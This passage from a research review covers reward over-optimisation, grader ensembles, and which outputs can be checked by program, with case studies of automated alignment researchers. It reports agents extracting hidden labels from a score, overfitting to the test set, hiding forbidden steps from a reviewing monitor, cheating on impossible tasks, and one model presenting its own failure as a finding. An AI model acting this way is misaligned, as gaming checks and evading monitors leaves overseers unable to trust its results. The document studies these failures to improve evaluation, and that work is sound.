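Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Peak scores were nearly equal with and without dropout, so a developer with a good reference grader could stop near the peak and gain little from dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop. It takes no extra grader calls and barely changed the score on the full training rubric.

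Gains were less consistent for smaller policies. Removing 60% of the criteria in the medical run did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the outputs also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Each setting had one run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing, 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant groups similar criteria and drops them together, so it removes both half the time. This variant improved the reference scores further at every model size. Neither version can penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

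### Ensembles of graders

Dropout in effect trains the policy against many partial rubrics. An ensemble combines scores from several graders, such as by taking the average or the lowest. If three graders give an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.67 and the lowest is 0.2. Taking the lowest removes the reward for an exploit that works on only two of the three graders, but it also gives good work a low score if one grader is too harsh.

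Most of the evidence is on graders that output only a score. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

The main concern with a panel of generative graders is that they may make the same mistakes. In the comparison of trajectories, the three best judges came from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot. They agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as a single judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts (about 90.1%). A panel of these models may therefore add little more than running one of them again.

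Running a judge repeatedly can even raise its false-positive rate. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before grading and took the majority vote of five runs. The average false-positive rate on empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72B Qwen judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B judge. The test introduced reasoning and voting together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of voting, and it again used fixed replies without training a policy.

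### Training the grader and the policy together

Training the grader on the policy's latest outputs could keep it accurate as the policy changes, if someone or something can label those outputs correctly. For code, tests can supply the labels.

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) kept a single 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights (here about 1% of the total). In one run, the adapter learned only to write programs, with test results as the reward. In the other, the same adapter also learned to pick the better of two programs and to repair failed ones.

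After five rounds, the shared adapter's KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times that of the adapter that only wrote programs (0.082 against 0.0024), despite its stronger KL penalty. Its training programs shortened from an average of 185 tokens to 95, while the other adapter's stayed near 180. On HumanEval, the shared adapter solved 77.1% of problems, compared with 79.6% for both the other adapter and the untrained model. That difference is only about four problems, from one run each, so the drift is much better evidence than the lower score. After the sixth round, the shared adapter's success on its training problems was at its highest, 69.6%, but its HumanEval score was still below the starting level.

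Tests provided the reward throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would exploit a grader that trains alongside it. It does suggest that training one small adapter both to write and to judge programs can move the policy far from its starting point. Learning to judge may not have been the main cause, because repairing programs had 20 times the weight of comparing them and the shared adapter also received more updates. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving each job its own adapter, but they haven't tested this yet.

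## Where automated verification is feasible

The most reliable protection against over-optimisation is a check that stays accurate however hard a policy optimises against it. Developers can write such a check for some outputs, but nobody yet knows how to write one for others.

### Four conditions and ten kinds of output

A program can provide a trustworthy training reward if four conditions hold:

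- Someone can specify success precisely enough for a program to recognise it.
- The check is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times.
- It relies on data and code that the policy can't see or change.
- Outputs that pass have the quality the developer wants.

Slow checks are often impractical because training needs so many of them. A training run with 1,000 steps, 32 tasks per step and eight outputs per task needs 256,000 checks. On one machine, these take about seven hours if each check takes a tenth of a second, but 58 years if each is a two-hour experiment. A check can also be precise, fast and tamper-proof and still measure the wrong thing, as when a proof checker approves a sorting program that returns an empty list.

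In the table, "checkable" means a careful developer can usually meet all four conditions. "Partly checkable" means a program can catch important faults but will miss others. "Judgement" means a program can check little of what matters.

| Output | Status | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Checkable | Whether the code parses | Nothing, as far as syntax goes |
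| Function behaviour | Checkable | Hidden tests or, with a proof, every input the specification allows | Whether the specification is complete |
| Speed | Checkable | Running time on fixed hardware, together with the correctness of the outputs | Speed on unusual workloads |
| Maintainability | Judgement | Duplicated code, very long functions | Whether another developer could safely change the code next year |
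| Data-pipeline integrity | Partly checkable | Row counts, formats, totals, copies shared by training and test sets | Whether dropping an odd-looking record was right |
| Reproduction of a result | Partly checkable | Whether a rerun gives the same number, if a rerun is affordable | Whether the design was sound, since a rerun repeats its flaws |
| Benchmark score | Partly checkable | The score itself, using hidden answers on a separate machine | Whether the score reflects ability outside the benchmark |
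| Causal claim | Partly checkable | Whether the effect appears in a randomised experiment | Without randomisation, whether an unmeasured factor explains the effect |
| Research plan | Judgement | Length, format, stated budget | Whether the plan would work, and whether the answer is worth having |
| Novelty | Judgement | Whether a search finds the same idea in earlier work | Whether the idea exists in other words, and whether the difference matters |

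For some of the outputs marked "judgement", the main obstacle to verification is cost. A developer could measure maintainability by having programmers work on the code for a year and counting the bugs they introduce, or test a research plan by carrying it out, but couldn't do this for every output in a training run. The obstacle to verifying novelty is that a search can't prove an idea is new, even though it can show that one is old.

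The label also doesn't mean that human judgement is reliable. For instance, the experts in Goel and colleagues' study were unanimous on only a third of the research goals.

### A research problem with a single score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate work on a real research problem that seems to meet all four conditions. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

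The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model has to predict which of two chat replies is better. The teacher labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student has to learn from them. The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

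The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They worked far more hours, 800 in total, but the gap is still large. The weights of the agents' own model didn't change, so this was a search guided by a score, like best-of-n selection with feedback between attempts.

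To protect the score, Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes. An agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned only the PGR. The agents still found several ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted.

In one method, the agents extracted hidden labels from the score. Suppose the test set has 1,000 questions, the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, as above. Changing one answer moves the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR by 0.005, up if the new answer is right and down if it is wrong. Each extra submission therefore reveals one label. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In this example, five corrected answers would add at most 0.025 to the PGR, but an agent with unlimited submissions could extract every label this way.

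In an extreme case, an agent trained many models with different random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the cycle. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under more practical limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still cheated.

On two further datasets, the agents found shortcuts. For mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. For code, where the model has to predict whether a program works, they wrote tests and ran the program. The labels they got this way may well have been right, but neither method involved learning from a weak teacher. Testing on data from a different source, the usual safeguard, did not catch such shortcuts because they worked there too. Wen and colleagues therefore used only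 the chat task for the search and kept mathematics and code for testing whether the resulting methods generalised.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers disqualified the hacks they detected. On the other datasets, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The 0.97 was therefore more than an accident of one dataset, although it is probably slightly too high because the agents could test repeatedly against the same questions.

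The methods had less success outside the small models. When the researchers tried one on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best-scoring method may be untested at that scale. They suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was at fault. One failed attempt isn't strong evidence, but it shows how a score can meet every other condition and still not imply the quality wanted, since the PGR measures how well a method works on two small models and the developer wants one that improves the next production model.

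### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

Chen and colleagues closed some of these loopholes in their August 2026 study. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten known failures out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and a separate evaluator tested those models. The agents never saw the test questions, so they couldn't extract labels by changing one answer at a time.

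Three to five benchmarks counted towards the score for each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how far the training had moved the model towards a perfect score of 1:

fraction closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven results. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40, and a single fraction of 0 makes the score 0. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents altogether.

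The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in almost every setting of Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise. This is good evidence that a varied set of checks, some of them hidden from the agents, can hold up against two days of searching by capable agents.

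The comparison with human researchers is weaker evidence. Twenty-eight researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the average human idea closed 20% of the gap and the agents' best methods closed 85%. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison.

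A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or hid a forbidden step from the reviewing model. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result. The true number of cheating attempts may be higher, since the monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, found only about 55% of the hacking commands in an average HackBench record. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating here because the agents' intentions still tend to show in their written reasoning, and warns that this may not be true of future models.

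Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because it tests fixes against an objective benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. That is only partly true, because some of the benchmarks score free-form answers with a learned grader, which may have its own biases.

The study also tested novelty in two extra runs, where agents could pursue a method only if a language model rated it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Because the agents had to satisfy that model, the higher scores are poor evidence that the methods were newer. In the Petri audits, the method rated more novel did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

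In a final test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This was a much better result on a production model than the one in April. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as independent evidence that the gains generalised.

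Another version of the report has a narrower, more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The approach needs a benchmark for each failure, and no benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has noticed. It also depends on quick feedback. Each method trained for about 30 minutes on one processor, so the agents could try hundreds. They could try far fewer for a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days.

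### Research that experts misjudge

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly in response to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it show one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people tend to misjudge in consistent ways.

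Their main example is a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new model covertly pursues aims of its own. Researchers can't measure this directly by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to test something related, such as honesty in staged situations, and then decide how much the result reveals about the model's behaviour elsewhere. A program can score the staged test, but deciding what the score implies is a fuzzy task.

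Asking people to approve the research doesn't solve the problem, because training on human approval, like training on a learned grader's scores, leaves the errors that the evaluator misses. Bowkis and colleagues add that a model's errors may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know where to look.

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the 20% is instead the chance that an assumption shared by all ten is false, the probability is 20%. Real cases fall in between, and it is hard to know where. Studies by copies of one model are more likely to share hidden assumptions than studies by different people.

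Bowkis and colleagues agree that science advances even though human research is also full of mistakes, but they attribute the progress to repeated testing, in which later work exposes earlier errors. An error in a safety assessment may become apparent only after a developer has released a dangerous model. Their argument is therefore strongest for high-stakes safety decisions and weaker for ordinary machine learning research, where people often discover that a result is false as soon as they try to build on it.

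The argument is also conceptual, and its evidence mostly concerns errors that people can still catch fairly easily. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. The claim that errors will become harder to catch as models improve is a prediction, though it is consistent with the finding that judges more often accept failed patches from stronger agents.

### Hard benchmarks and broken ones

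In the study that introduced HackBench, Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could build good benchmarks for automated research. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to build a benchmark of ten research tasks and improve it over ten rounds. In each round, two models, including Muse Spark itself, attempted the tasks. Lower scores counted as better because a useful benchmark should be hard for current models.

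A broken task also produces a low score on this measure, since its instructions may be impossible to follow or its grading script may reject correct answers. An agent that only tries to make the solvers fail can therefore write impossible tasks. To prevent this, Li and colleagues required the agent to supply its own solution that scored at least 0.9 under the real grading script. A language model then judged whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and whether it was correct, feasible and useful, and gave an overall verdict. The agent could build only on rounds that passed all five judgements.

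The judges found faults that the scores couldn't reveal. In one case, the files given to the solvers contained the answers, so the solvers got nearly everything right, just as they would on a benchmark that was too easy. In another, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university's home page. One version had the lowest score of its run so far, 47.4, and would have become the basis for the next round if a judge hadn't found it infeasible. The run continued from an earlier version and reached 43.5 three rounds later, with all five judgements in its favour.

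Li and colleagues also varied how much direction a person gave at the start. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model can avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed. The table gives the scores of two models that were not used to build the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron 3.5 (30B) | Claude Opus 5 |
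|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 52 | 84.4 |

Detailed direction made the benchmarks harder for both models, while a single sentence of direction had much less effect. Advice during the work also helped. Progress on a third benchmark, about bugs that silently spoil a training run, had stalled after five rounds. Li and colleagues continued from there both with and without human instructions. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the final version made with three instructions and 88.1 on the one made without them.

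These results come from single runs with ten tasks each, so the exact differences mean little. The detailed condition supplied the source material as well as the instructions, and it isn't clear which mattered more. On Graveyard Bench, detailed direction lowered Claude Opus 5's score by only 6 points but Nemotron's by 23, so part of the added difficulty may affect only weaker models.

A more basic problem is that Muse Spark built the benchmarks, attempted them and judged their quality, so a fault it can't detect could pass through every stage. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as they improve, but say nobody yet knows how to delegate choosing which problems are worth making difficult.

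People don't build benchmarks very reliably either. The research group Epoch AI reported that its latest reviews found one benchmark sound and three flawed, with too little information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). An agent that built benchmarks as well as the average human team would still need careful checking.

### Work that Epoch AI graded by hand

Epoch AI has also tested how much benchmark scores leave out. Its early essay *How close is AI to taking my job* argued for giving models people's actual work and grading the results subjectively, because benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same limits. Epoch AI has since turned this idea into a set of 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees.

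In the October 2026 round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and an employee who handed in such work would have had to revise it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

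In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and produced real numbers, so a grader that checked only whether the code finished and the logs were genuine would have missed the mistake.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round, which tested newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, even though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were about equal at the top of its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra in the hand-graded test, a gap that a developer who knew only their benchmark scores would have had no reason to expect.

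Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and hand grading has its own errors. Epoch's standards may also reflect house style as much as quality, especially in graphics. Still, the hand grades measure something closer to what an employer wants, and they reveal differences between models that the benchmarks miss.

### Better metrics or human judgement

Wen and colleagues are optimistic about how much research can become checkable. They think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations. In their view, if people can find measures that agents can improve without exploiting them, the agents can do much of the remaining work, and may make up for poor instincts about which ideas are promising by running many experiments. Anthropic goes further and suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train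 models to evaluate fuzzy work, such as planning a research project.

The set of checkable tasks is growing. Chen and colleagues turned ten loosely defined failures into scores that agents could improve, and they propose a tool that would build an evaluation from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. A program could easily catch even GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment, just by counting the runs that returned no answer.

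But someone has to think of that check first, and a list of checks based on past mistakes won't include one for the next mistake. This is the main reason to think that some research will continue to need human judgement. Designing an evaluation is itself a research output, and Li and colleagues found that agents did it poorly without detailed human direction. Better metrics may therefore move the human work from judging results to judging metrics. That would still save a lot of labour, because one person can check a metric that an agent then uses thousands of times. But each mistake in judging a metric also does more harm, because it affects every result that depends on that metric.

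Bowkis and colleagues partly disagree with both sides. They doubt that success on measurable tasks will carry over to the hardest research, but they also think human judgement is too unreliable there to be the answer. As one alternative, they discuss breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. However, some parts may be just as hard, and nobody has a good method for combining answers that depend on one another.

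They also propose two ways to test the disagreement. Researchers could give agents tasks that only experts can judge, then measure how well non-experts supervise the work with different kinds of help. Or they could use research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the answer exists but the model hasn't seen it. Success on either test would be evidence that supervision can extend beyond what the supervisor can check directly, although only for questions that somebody has already answered.
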